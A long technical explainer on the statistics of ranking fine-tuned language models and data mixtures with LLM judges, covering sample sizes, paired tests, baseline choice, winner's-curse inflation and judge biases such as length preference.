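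With a judge that only picks winners, the share would be lower still. Suppose that on some prompt a share $p$ of the candidates beats the baseline. If preferences are transitive, two candidates chosen at random get different verdicts with a probability of about

$$2p(1-p)$$

If the only verdicts are win and loss, the share of candidate pairs with different verdicts is at most 50%, when half the candidates beat the baseline, and falls to 18% when 90% do. The shares of 45% and 61% come from a five-step scale, where a slight win and a clear win count as different verdicts.

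A developer can check whether a baseline is suitable with a small sample. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated the informative share from ten prompts and a few randomly chosen models. With three models, the estimates correlated at more than 0.86 with the figures from the full data. The estimates also reliably showed that the strongest and weakest models were poor baselines.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

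The informative share determines how large the prompt set has to be. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the sign test, which ignores prompts on which two candidates get the same verdict and asks whether one candidate did better on clearly more than half of the rest. If the true share is $p$, the number of informative prompts needed is

$$n = \left( \frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5} \right)^2$$

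The constant 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The researchers then divided by the informative share to get the total:

| Split on informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total if 61% are informative | Total if 45% are informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55:45 | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60:40 | 153 | 251 | 341 |
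| 65:35 | 67 | 110 | 149 |

A developer therefore needs more than the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard-v2.0 to detect a 55:45 split, whichever baseline they choose. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test needs fewer prompts because it also uses the size of each difference, such as whether a win was clear or slight. In the researchers' simulation with an average baseline, it reduced the number of prompts needed from 1,143 to 930.

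These totals are too low for most developers because they assume a one-sided test, which is appropriate only if the developer decided in advance which candidate should be better. A two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction, needs about 783 informative prompts to detect a 55:45 split.

The calculation also treats prompts as independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) discusses DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for the similarity between questions on the same passage tripled the standard error. The calculation would also understate the standard error for a prompt set with twenty variations on each request.

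### A paired test of two mixtures

Suppose mixtures A and B score 54% and 51% against the same baseline on 1,000 prompts, with no ties. If the developer treats the two win rates as independent, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{1000} + \frac{0.51 \times 0.49}{1000}} \approx 0.022$$

The difference of 0.03 is about 1.3 standard errors. Two equally good mixtures would produce a difference at least this large about 18% of the time.

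But the win rates are not independent, because both mixtures answered the same prompts and faced the same baseline responses. The developer should compare the verdicts prompt by prompt:

| | B beats the baseline | B loses |
|---|---|---|
| **A beats the baseline** | 375 | 165 |
| **A loses** | 135 | 325 |

The mixtures differ on 300 prompts, of which 165 favor A and 135 favor B. For the sign test,

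$$z = \frac{165 - 135}{\sqrt{165 + 135}} \approx 1.7$$

The gap is still three points, but its standard error has fallen from 2.2 points to 1.7. Two independent candidates with these win rates would have differed on about 500 prompts. These two differed on only 300, because they tended to win on the same prompts, for instance where the baseline had happened to give a poor response. Pairing removes this shared variation. In Miller's notation,

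$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

and the covariance is positive when the candidates find the same prompts easy or hard. The reduction costs nothing, but the developer must have kept the verdict on each prompt. An interval around each candidate's win rate is not enough, because it doesn't show how often the two candidates won on the same prompts.

Even the paired result is weak. Equally good mixtures would produce a $z$ at least this large, in either direction, about 8% of the time, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.4 to 6.4 points. A one-sided test would just pass the usual 5% threshold, but a developer who chooses the direction after seeing which mixture is ahead has in effect run a two-sided test. The result doesn't show that the mixtures are equally good either. If the true split is 55:45, an experiment of this size would detect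 it only about 41% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the developer would need about 2,600 prompts, because only 30% of them are informative.

Published rankings often separate models by gaps that could be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for significance tests, reanalyzed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

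New prompts are better, but if there are no more, the developer can have each candidate answer the existing ones several times and average the verdicts. Unlike asking the judge about the same response again, this also averages out random variation in the candidate's answers. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) used 500 programming problems to compare two training runs that started from the same model. A paired test with one attempt per problem gave $z = 1.7$, as in the example above, and averaging over five successive checkpoints of each run gave $z = 3.5$. All of Wang's data come from tasks with a correct answer, so the gain may be different for a judge's preferences.

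### When to compare candidates directly

The simplest way to strengthen the comparison is to show the judge A's and B's responses side by side. In the example, both mixtures beat the baseline on 375 prompts and both lost on 325, so the sign test excludes those 700. A direct comparison could show which response was better on each of them. If the judge preferred A on 55% of all 1,000 prompts, $z$ would be 3.2. The advantage might be smaller, but the comparison would no longer depend on transitivity.

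Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise developers to avoid an outside baseline when they can. With up to three candidates, they recommend comparing every pair. Three candidates form three pairs, so this takes no more verdicts than comparing each with an outside model. If one model is the natural comparison for all the others, they recommend using it as the baseline and drawing no conclusions about how the others compare with each other. In their example, a researcher comparing a new training method with a similar existing one uses the newly trained model as the baseline. A developer choosing a data mixture could use the model trained on the current mixture, since every candidate has to improve on it.

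They recommend an outside baseline only for ranking four or more models. That baseline should come from the middle of the group, and the developer should report the share of informative prompts with the results. For a larger set of mixtures, a sensible compromise is to rank them all against one baseline and then compare the top-ranked ones directly, on new prompts if possible.

### Replacing a saturated baseline

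A baseline from the middle of the range does not stay there, because the candidates improve and the baseline does not. Suppose each new version of a model is good enough to beat the previous one on 60% of prompts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this multiplies its odds of beating any fixed baseline by 1.5. The effect on the win rate depends on where it started:

| Old version's win rate | New version's win rate | Gain in points | Prompts needed |
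|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 10 | about 385 |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 | about 1,260 |
| 97% | 98.0% | 1.0 | about 4,000 |

The last column assumes a two-sided test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and treats the two win rates as independent. The improvement is the same in every row, but the developer needs ten times as many prompts to detect it in the bottom row as in the top row. A developer who watched only the win rate might think progress had stopped. Comparing the two versions directly would take about 194 prompts in every row.

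Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that a baseline "cannot be static" and has to change with the models it is used to rank. But changing it causes a sudden drop in the win rate, say from 87% to 55%, even though the candidate is the same. The most reliable way to keep win rates comparable over time is to store every candidate's responses. When the baseline changes, the same judge can compare the stored responses with the new baseline's, and the developer can recalculate all the past win rates. For ten past candidates and 1,000 prompts, that takes 10,000 verdicts if the judge sees each pair once.

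If the old responses are gone, the developer can link the two scales by comparing the new baseline with the old one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds add up:

$$\ln\frac{w_{\text{old}}}{1-w_{\text{old}}} = \ln\frac{w_{\text{new}}}{1-w_{\text{new}}} + \ln\frac{v}{1-v}$$

Here $w_{\text{new}}$ and $w_{\text{old}}$ are the candidate's win rates against the two baselines, and $v$ is the new baseline's win rate against the old one. If $v$ is 85% and the candidate's win rate against the new baseline is 55%, the log-odds are 1.73 and 0.20. Their sum, 1.94, corresponds to a win rate of 87% against the old baseline.

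The link assumes transitivity, so it is only approximate. In the Claude 3 Opus example, Xu and colleagues expected 68% and observed 72%, so the link can be wrong by several points. The developer can check it by comparing a few recent candidates with both baselines, and should give little weight to small differences between results from before and after the change.

It is best to change the baseline early. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the estimated link between the two baselines, in log-odds, is about 0.09 if the new baseline beats the old one 85% of the time, but about 0.19 if it wins 97% of the time, because the estimate then depends on only 30 losses. It is reasonable to start looking for a replacement when the win rate reaches about 80%. The judge and its instructions should stay the same during the change, or the developer won't know which change moved the win rate.

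## Ranking candidate fine-tuning mixtures

A developer who combines four data sources in steps of ten percentage points has 286 possible mixtures. A judge can evaluate a mixture only after the developer has fine-tuned a model on it, so the developer will never test most of them. The developer has to decide which mixtures to try, how to rank the resulting models, and how far to trust the top model's result.

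### The selection loop

*Gemma* describes the side-by-side comparison, but not how the team proposed mixtures or combined the results. A full procedure could run as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model on the current mixture and store its responses to every held-out prompt. This model is the baseline.
2. Propose new mixtures, for example by raising or lowering the share of one source at a time.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the same pretrained model on each mixture, with the same number of training tokens and the same settings.
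4. Have each fine-tuned model respond to the held-out prompts, with a separate prompt set for each ability.
5. Have the judge compare each response with the baseline's, in random order, and compute a win rate for each mixture on each prompt set.
6. Discard any mixture that falls below a minimum on one of the sets, and rank the rest by a weighted average of their win rates.
7. Compare the top few directly with each other on new prompts, and have people rate a sample of the responses.
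8. Make the winner the new baseline, propose mixtures close to it, and repeat until the gains are too small to matter.

The amount of training has to be equal across mixtures, because otherwise one could rank higher just by containing more data. One round with 16 mixtures and four sets of 250 prompts takes 16 fine-tuning runs and 16,000 verdicts.

Comparing finalists directly can change the order they got from comparisons with a baseline. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compares two models with a common baseline. The first had SFT on curated examples. The second also had direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The SFT model won 51.3% of its comparisons with the baseline and lost 14.4%, while the DPO model won 45.8% and lost 12.7%. If the remaining comparisons are treated as ties and each tie counts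 as half a win, the SFT model ranks first, with a win rate of 68.4% against 66.6%. But when assessors compared the two models directly, they preferred the DPO model more often. The 1.8-point gap may well be due to chance, and gaps of that size are common among finalists.

### When one mixture is more helpful and another is safer

Suppose four mixtures have these win rates against the current one:

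| Mixture | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 56% | 47% |
| B | 54% | 52% |
| C | 51% | 55% |
| D | 50% | 51% |

The developer can drop D, because B does better on both measures. Choosing among A, B and C involves a trade-off. In a weighted average, C ranks first if helpfulness gets less than 50% of the weight, B if it gets between 50% and 71%, and A if it gets more. The developer should fix the weight before seeing the results, because afterward they could easily find one that justifies the mixture they already preferred.

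A minimum safety score is often easier to justify than a weight on safety. If no new mixture may be less safe than the current one, A is excluded and B is the most helpful of the rest. But it is hard to show that B meets the minimum. With 400 safety prompts, the number in Gemma's human evaluation, the 95% interval around B's 52% runs from about 47% to 57%. It would take about 2,400 prompts to put the whole interval above the 50% minimum. Safety prompt sets are often the smallest in an evaluation, even though enforcing a minimum requires a precise measurement.

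A win rate is also an incomplete measure of safety, because it only shows which response was better. If both models give instructions for making a poison, one may still win. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* let assessors mark both responses as failures, and they did so in 14.4% of comparisons between the SFT model and the baseline. Ordinary scoring would have recorded those as ties. A developer should therefore also count how often each model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

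Some changes involve no trade-off. For instance, the examples of hedging, refusal and attribution made the Gemma models more factual without lowering their other results. Since the shares can take any value, the developer can also try a mixture halfway between A and C before choosing either.

### Trials on a smaller scale

Fine-tuning a large model 16 times is expensive, so developers first try mixtures on a smaller model. Most of the research concerns pretraining. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) describes searching for a mixture with a 1-million-parameter model, then fully training a 1-billion-parameter model on the chosen mixture. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes methods that train small models on a few mixtures, fit a function that predicts performance from the proportions of data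 in a mixture, and look for the mixture with the best prediction. A developer could fit such a function to win rates to estimate the quality of mixtures without training a model on each one.

The best mixture for a small model may not be the best for a large one. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), the best share of knowledge-rich text rose with model size, while the best shares of mathematics and code fell.

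Fine-tuning adds another difficulty, because the small and large models may have had different pretraining data and so need different fine-tuning data. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, avoid this by using the full-size model with less data. But they found that the best mixture proportions also depend on the amount of data, though less so as the amount grows.

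Two versions of one model can perform best with different data. *CrowdSelect* (2025) reports results for 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models fine-tuned on eight subsets of a dataset, one of them chosen at random. The subset that ranked first for the instruction-tuned version, with 81.2 on the judge-scored benchmark Arena-Hard, ranked sixth for the pretrained version, with 73.7, below the random subset's 76.0. Small trials are therefore a reasonable way to eliminate clearly bad mixtures, but the developer should rerun the remaining ones on the model that will be released, with the full amount of data.

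### Scoring examples one by one

Another way to save training runs is to have a language model score each training example, then fine-tune once on the examples with the highest scores. AlpaGasus, from 2023, did this with the instruction data behind Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford. DEITA, from the same period, uses two scoring models distilled from proprietary language models, one for the complexity of the instruction and one for the quality of the response. It also skips examples too similar to ones it has already chosen.

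Recent work still scores individual examples. *LM-mixup* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to rate examples for rarity, complexity and informativeness, and treated those with an overall rating of at least 4 out of 5 as high quality. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes a family of Portuguese language models, required fine-tuning examples to score at least 4.5, except in the general instruction following category. That category made up 80.1% of the tokens, so the filter applied to only about a fifth of the final mixture.

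Scoring individual examples takes much less compute than ranking mixtures, but the judge can only guess from the text how the data will affect the model, whereas a judge that compares fine-tuned models evaluates that effect directly. Two hundred excellent explanations of the same programming concept would all get high scores, although the model might learn little from the last 190. A set of high-scoring examples may also contain hardly any refusals, and no single score would reveal this.

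### A judged test of selected subsets

Han and Huang combined the two approaches by selecting examples individually and then having a judge compare the resulting models. Their own selection rule gives the model one example as a demonstration and measures how much easier it then finds related, difficult examples. They used this rule and four earlier ones to pick a tenth of the examples in two synthetic instruction datasets, Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on each subset, and GPT-4.1-mini compared these models with ones fine-tuned on all the data. The judge saw each pair in both orders, on prompts from five public test sets. Converted to win rates, the results were:

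| Selection rule | Llama, Alpaca-GPT4 | Mistral, Alpaca-GPT4 | Llama, WizardLM | Mistral, WizardLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Huang's | 60.8% | 63.1% | 58.5% | 65.4% |
| IFD | 59.9% | 62.4% | 59.3% | 64.7% |
| SelectIT | 57.3% | 61.4% | 58.8% | 64.1% |
| NUGGETS | 56.7% | 60.1% | 56.7% | 62.5% |
| DEITA | 53.8% | 55.0% | 55.7% | 57.0% |

Every subset beat the full dataset. When Han and Huang varied the subset size for Llama on Alpaca-GPT4, their rule did best with 15% of the data and slightly worse with 20%.

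But this comparison doesn't include a random tenth of the data, so it can't show how much of the gain came from choosing good examples and how much from using fewer. This gap is serious because Han and Huang also found almost the same win rate for models trained on two very different subsets of Alpaca-GPT4. One was the top tenth by IFD, which selects examples whose instructions do little to help the model predict the response, and the other was the top tenth by a simpler version of Han and Huang's score. The subsets had only 10.1% of their examples in common, about what two random tenths would share. Han and Huang did include a random subset in a separate test on medical data, where their selection beat it on every measure, but that test used exam questions and no judge.

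The models the judge preferred did worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama scored 52.8% when trained on Han and Huang's tenth of WizardLM and 55.4% when trained on all of it. Mistral scored 29.4% and 32.4%, respectively.

The paper also reports AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for longer answers. Han and Huang's subset did better than the full data for Llama on Alpaca-GPT4 and for Mistral on WizardLM. For Llama on WizardLM, all five subsets scored below the full data's 14.75%. For Mistral on Alpaca-GPT4, the paper lists the same full-data figures as for Llama, which is probably a copying error.

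### Choosing a mixture by validation loss

A developer can rank mixtures by validation loss, but not by training loss, because they measure validation loss on the same held-out examples for every model. Ranking by validation loss requires no generated responses or judge.

Li and colleagues used this validation loss to calculate the best mixture from a few small runs. They predict the loss on domain $i$ as

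$$L_i \approx C_i\left(N_i + k_i\,(N - N_i)^{\alpha_i}\right)^{-\beta_i} + E_i$$

where $N_i$ is the number of training tokens from that domain and $N$ is the total. The term with $k_i$ represents how much the other domains help. For example, practice in following instructions also helps a model solve mathematics problems. $E_i$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and the exponent $\beta_i$ sets how quickly more data reduces the rest.

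To fit these constants, they trained one model on equal amounts of instruction following, mathematics and code. They then changed the amount from one domain at a time to a third, a half, twice and three times the original. This takes 13 runs and about 29 million tokens in all. As a check, they trained models on a grid of 21 mixtures, which takes 4.2 billion tokens at their largest data budget of 200 million per model. Models trained on the calculated mixtures had a perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, only 0.66% higher on average than the best in the grid.

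A low validation loss doesn't guarantee good responses. Li and colleagues also calculated new domain shares for Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection. For Llama 3.1 70B, the new mixture reduced perplexity on held-out examples of precise instruction following from 2.167 to 2.056, but the score on IFEval, which tests whether responses obey explicit instructions, fell from 65.3 to 51.2. The researchers suggest that the model overfitted because they had to repeat the few examples from this domain many times. The model's average over six tests still rose from 61.1 to 63.8. On a second collection, Orca, validation loss didn't track test results at all.

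Zhang, Wang and Li (2026), in *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, used validation loss to test whether example scores are enough. They selected 1,000 examples from a pool of 50,000 in eight domains and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. Their method first trains on some trial mixtures to learn how many examples to take from each domain, and then picks the most valuable examples within each one. These are some of the results:

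| Selection method | Reduction in validation loss |
|---|---|
| Learned shares, best examples in each domain | 0.694 |
| Equal shares, best examples in each domain | 0.666 |
| Best examples overall | 0.603 |
| Random examples | 0.549 |
| All 50,000 examples | 0.548 |
| DEITA | 0.531 |

DEITA's high-scoring examples did no better than random ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to interactions between examples. They model the value of a set $S$ as

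$$u(S) \approx \sum_{j \in S} v_j + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} \varphi_{ij}$$

where $v_j$ is the value of an example on its own and $\varphi_{ij}$ is what two examples add, or lose, by being together. Scoring examples one by one leaves out the second sum. In about 100 groups of three that the researchers measured, including it reduced the average prediction error from 0.014 to 0.004.

The results support the paper's title less clearly than they first seem to. Choosing the shares well helped, but in this experiment the example scores mattered at least as much. The top three rows rely on a compute-heavy estimate of each example's value. With EL2N, a score that takes much less compute, the learned shares achieved 0.597 and the best examples overall achieved 0.567. The better mixture therefore added 0.030, while the better example scores added 0.097. Zhang and colleagues write that EL2N recovers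 97% of their method's result, but the share is 86% by these figures and 94% by those for a larger pool.

They also found that the learned shares had no advantage over equal ones when they fine-tuned with very few adjustable weights, and that the advantage grew with the number of weights. A developer who uses few adjustable weights in trial runs to save money may therefore see no difference between mixtures that would perform differently in the final model.

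Validation loss is precise and takes little compute, but it measures the probability a model assigns to responses someone else wrote, and a good assistant may answer well in quite different words. A judge evaluates the model's own responses, but its scores are noisier and it has its own biases. A developer can use validation loss to narrow down the mixtures and a judge to choose among those that remain.

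### Adding tests with known answers

Some researchers combine a judge with benchmarks that have correct answers. *WILDCHAT-50M* (2025) introduces a hand-assembled fine-tuning mixture called RE-WILD and evaluates it with both kinds of test because each has its own distortions. GPT-4o-mini is the judge for general chat. The paper also finds that the choice of model to write the training responses has "strong and unpredictable effects" on the results, which is a good reason to train and test candidates rather than predict their quality.

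*Fixing It in Post* (2025) compares public post-training datasets. For its main evaluation, it lists only standard benchmarks in areas such as knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following. These benchmarks avoid a judge's biases, but they don't cover open-ended responses, where the mixture of conversation and safety data matters most.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

The mixture with the highest win rate is usually good, but it has usually been lucky as well. Suppose a developer tries 16 mixtures whose true win rates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Each measured win rate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, about what 1,000 prompts without ties would give. The measured win rates then have a standard deviation of

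$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 1.89$$

If the values follow a normal distribution, the highest of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will appear to be $1.77 \times 1.89$, or about 3.3 points, better than the average mixture. True differences make up only $1/(1 + 2.56)$, or 28%, of the variance, so the winner's expected true lead is 28% of 3.3, or about 0.9 points. The truly best mixture is about 1.8 points above average, but it often doesn't rank first.

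Trying more mixtures makes the exaggeration worse unless the developer also collects more verdicts. The following table shows what happens when 16,000 verdicts are divided among different numbers of mixtures:

| Mixtures | Prompts for each | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,000 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 2,000 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| 32 | 500 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
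| 64 | 250 | 7.9 | 0.7 |

The winner of 64 mixtures appears to lead by six times as much as the winner of four, but its true lead is slightly smaller. Choosing from eight mixtures gives about the same true lead as choosing from 16 and needs half as many training runs.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. When the models trained on the mixtures all answer the same prompts, part of the error is common to all of them and doesn't affect the ranking. If sharing prompts reduces the independent error to 1.2 points, the top-ranked of 16 mixtures has an apparent lead of 2.8 points and a true lead of 1.1.

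The simplest correction is to test the winner again on new prompts, because the luck that helped it win on the first set doesn't carry over. If the average mixture beats the baseline 52% of the time, the winner will beat it about 55.3% of the time on the first set and, on average, 52.9% on the second. The developer should report the second figure. Since only one model needs testing, the new set can be large. With 5,000 prompts, the 95% interval is about ±1.4 points. If the developer tests several finalists on the second set and picks the best, that score is inflated too, though by less, and the final estimate needs a third set.

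Without new prompts, the developer could multiply the winner's lead by the 28%. But that share depends on how much the mixtures truly differ, and 16 win rates are too few to estimate this well. In this example, the estimate of the true variance would be 1.0 with a standard error of 1.3.

The problem also affects published comparisons. In *CrowdSelect*, the top four subsets for the instruction-tuned Llama scored between 79.5 and 81.2, with 95% intervals of roughly ±1 to 2 points, so the top subset may have ranked first by chance. For each of five benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues report the best result from any setting of their method. They disclose this, but it gives their method several chances to score well by luck on each benchmark.

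Training has random elements, such as the order of the examples, so a second model trained on the winning mixture may be worse than the first. Testing the first model on new prompts doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, so the developer has to train on the same mixture more than once.

New prompts also don't remove the judge's biases. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an evaluator's errors do harm when they favor some candidates over others, whereas overrating every response by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. In one case he describes, a revised prompt raised a system's pass rate with a judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, although the system was no more precise at finding defects. Likewise, a judge that favors long answers, or answers in a style like its own, will prefer the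 mixture that produces them on any set of prompts.

### Whether the best SFT model is still the best after reinforcement learning

Developers usually choose a mixture based on how models perform after SFT, but users get the model only after reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the best model after SFT is still the best after reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and evaluated them after each stage on seven mathematics benchmarks.

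One experiment varied the number of examples and the number of passes over them for Llama 3 8B. Scores after SFT explained 43% of the variance in scores after reinforcement learning. The model with the best SFT score often did not have the best final score. For example, eight passes over the same data gave better SFT scores than two, but visibly worse final results. For one Qwen3 model, SFT scores rose substantially with more examples while final scores stayed the same.

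The experiments closest to choosing a mixture kept the training fixed and varied the data, using the shortest solutions, the longest, random ones, or combinations of these. The rank correlation between scores before and after reinforcement learning was 0.69 for Llama and 0.70 for a Mistral model. Short solutions raised SFT scores quickly because they resembled what the model already wrote, but they prepared the model less well for reinforcement learning.

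Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct, predicted the final scores better. Its rank correlation with them was 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral. Reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one, and Pass@64 measures how likely the model is to do so in 64 attempts. For example, a model that solves a problem in 4 of 256 attempts has a 1.6% chance of success in one attempt but a Pass@64 of 69%.

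All these results come from mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer. Kang and colleagues did not study judge win rates or RLHF. The ranking may be more reliable in RLHF if a strong KL penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model, or less reliable if the reward model has flaws that some SFT models are more likely to exploit. A developer who can afford it should run full RLHF on models trained on two or three of the best mixtures and have the judge compare the final policies. Stopping those runs early would save money, but Kang and colleagues warn that the model that improves fastest at first may not end up the best.

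## Where judges err when they compare fine-tuned models

Suppose two mixtures are equally good, but the model trained on mixture A gives the longer response on 70% of prompts. The judge picks the longer response on a fifth of the prompts and judges the rest fairly. A's expected win rate against B is then

$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 54\%$$

If a judge prefers one of two equally good models 54% of the time, that result is about 2.5 standard errors above an even split with 1,000 prompts and 8 with 10,000. Adding prompts therefore makes the developer more certain of a difference in quality that doesn't exist.

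When a judge compares two data mixtures, which one its mistakes favor matters more than how many mistakes it makes. A judge that is wrong on only a tenth of the prompts can still rank the two incorrectly if all its mistakes favor the same one.

### Agreement with people

The early case for using models as judges was that they agreed with people. In Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of pairs without ties, while two experts agreed with each other on 81%. But the 85% leaves out pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped, because the researchers counted those as ties.

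Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, compared the verdicts of 21 judges with the reference labels in 17 public datasets. Some of the labels record which response a person preferred. Others, such as those in JudgeBench, depend on which response is correct. These are the results for six of the judges:

| Judge | Accuracy on JudgeBench | Agreement with Chatbot Arena users |
|---|---|---|
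| Kimi-K3 | 93.5% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 90.9% | 64.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.3% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.9% | 62.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 61.7% | 59.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 59.7% | 57.9% |

Kimi-K3 is about 32 points more accurate than Mistral Small on JudgeBench, but its agreement with users is only 5 points higher. Newer judges are much better at finding the correct answer but only slightly better at predicting which answer a user will prefer.

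Part of the reason is that people disagree with each other. If 70% of users would prefer response A to response B, a judge that always sides with the majority will match a single user's vote only 70% of the time, and two users will match each other 58% of the time. Agreement of 64% could mean the judge is almost as good as possible, or that its choices often differ from those of most users. The developer needs several people's votes on the same pairs to tell which.

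Cao and colleagues also asked the judges to compare the responses on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity, specificity and factual accuracy. Even when two judges preferred different responses, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of an attribute. This excludes two judges with severe position bias. Seven people showed a similar pattern on a small set of cases. For example, all seven found one answer about buying a stand mixer more concise and the other more vivid, but they split three to three on which was better, with one abstention.

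Such a split is a matter of taste, but judges sometimes disagree about facts too. When two judges preferred different responses, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time.

A developer can adjust a judge's tastes by changing how much each attribute counts. Cao and colleagues' method predicts the preferred response from the judge's attribute verdicts:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k d_k\Big)$$

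Here $d_k$ records which response the judge rates as having more of attribute $k$. The developer fits the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$ to the reference labels. On the 11 datasets whose labels record preferences, this raised average agreement from 63.5% to 68.5%. But on JudgeBench, average accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.9%, and Kimi-K3's fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. The method is therefore better suited to open-ended conversation than to questions with a correct answer. It also takes 174 calls to the judge for each pair, because the judge compares the responses on every attribute in both orders. The researchers also tested a version with only six attributes.

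### Mistakes about correctness

A judge can score well on one benchmark and still miss some kinds of mistakes. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a judge as right on a JudgeBench pair only if it chooses the correct response in both orders. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 86.8% of pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 66.4% and GPT-4o on 51.1%. On JudgeBench-Pro, a harder version with features meant to trigger judges' biases, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 71.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 15.6%, well below the rate for guessing.

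The researchers also planted mistakes in correct answers by inventing a fact, reversing a piece of logic, exaggerating a claim or leaving out a necessary qualification. On a subset of 139 difficult pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, 76.3%, but it chose the correct answer only 36.7% of the time when the wrong one lacked a necessary qualification. Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.7% on those pairs, despite a lower overall accuracy of 68.3%.

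Only 30 pairs had a missing qualification, so the differences between judges are uncertain. Still, five of the seven judges scored below 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. An answer without a qualification is probably easier to read and sounds more confident.

This weakness could affect which mixture a developer chooses. Examples of hedging made Gemma 3 more factual, but a judge that prefers unqualified answers would score a mixture containing them too low. The developer could change the rubric to credit necessary qualifications, or choose a judge that is good at detecting this type of mistake. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* recommends choosing judges by the types of mistake they detect, but does not test whether this leads to better decisions.

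### How length control works

Many judges prefer long responses. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) measured this effect by prompting one version of GPT-4-Turbo for different levels of detail. The model's win rate against its own ordinary responses was 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when it was asked to be concise while still giving all the necessary information.

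Some newer judges have the same bias. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* includes a set of pairs that at least one judge had misjudged. On this set, Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct answer both before and after a formal rewrite of the two answers in 73.9% of cases. When padding doubled the length of the wrong answer, the model chose correctly both before and after in only 32.2%. The padding must therefore have changed at least 41.7% of its verdicts from right to wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.7% on both tests.

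Dubois and colleagues correct for length with a regression, which estimates how the judge would have voted if both responses had been equally long. For a candidate $m$, a baseline $b$ and a prompt $x$, the formula is

$$P(m \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\left( (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_{m,b} \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x \right)$$

The first term is the difference in quality between the models. The second is the effect of length, where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two responses and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference. The $\tanh$ levels off, so an extra paragraph matters less when one response is already much longer than the other. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and the $\psi$ values let the effect of difficulty vary by model.

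To calculate a corrected win rate, the developer would:

1. Collect the judge's verdicts and the response lengths for every model and prompt.
2. Fit one regression to all the models together to estimate the difficulty of each prompt.
3. Keep those difficulties fixed and fit the other coefficients for each model separately.
4. Set the length term to zero, calculate the predicted preference for each prompt, and average the results.

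For example, suppose the quality term is 0.1, $\phi$ is 0.8, and the candidate's responses are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we ignore prompt difficulty, the uncorrected win rate is $\sigma(0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.76)$, or 67%. Removing the length term lowers it to $\sigma(0.1)$, or 52.5%.

Length control reduced the difference between the two GPT-4-Turbo results. The detailed version's win rate fell from 64.3% to 51.6%, and the concise version's rose from 22.9% to 41.9%. Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for this improvement was fairly weak ($p = 0.07$).

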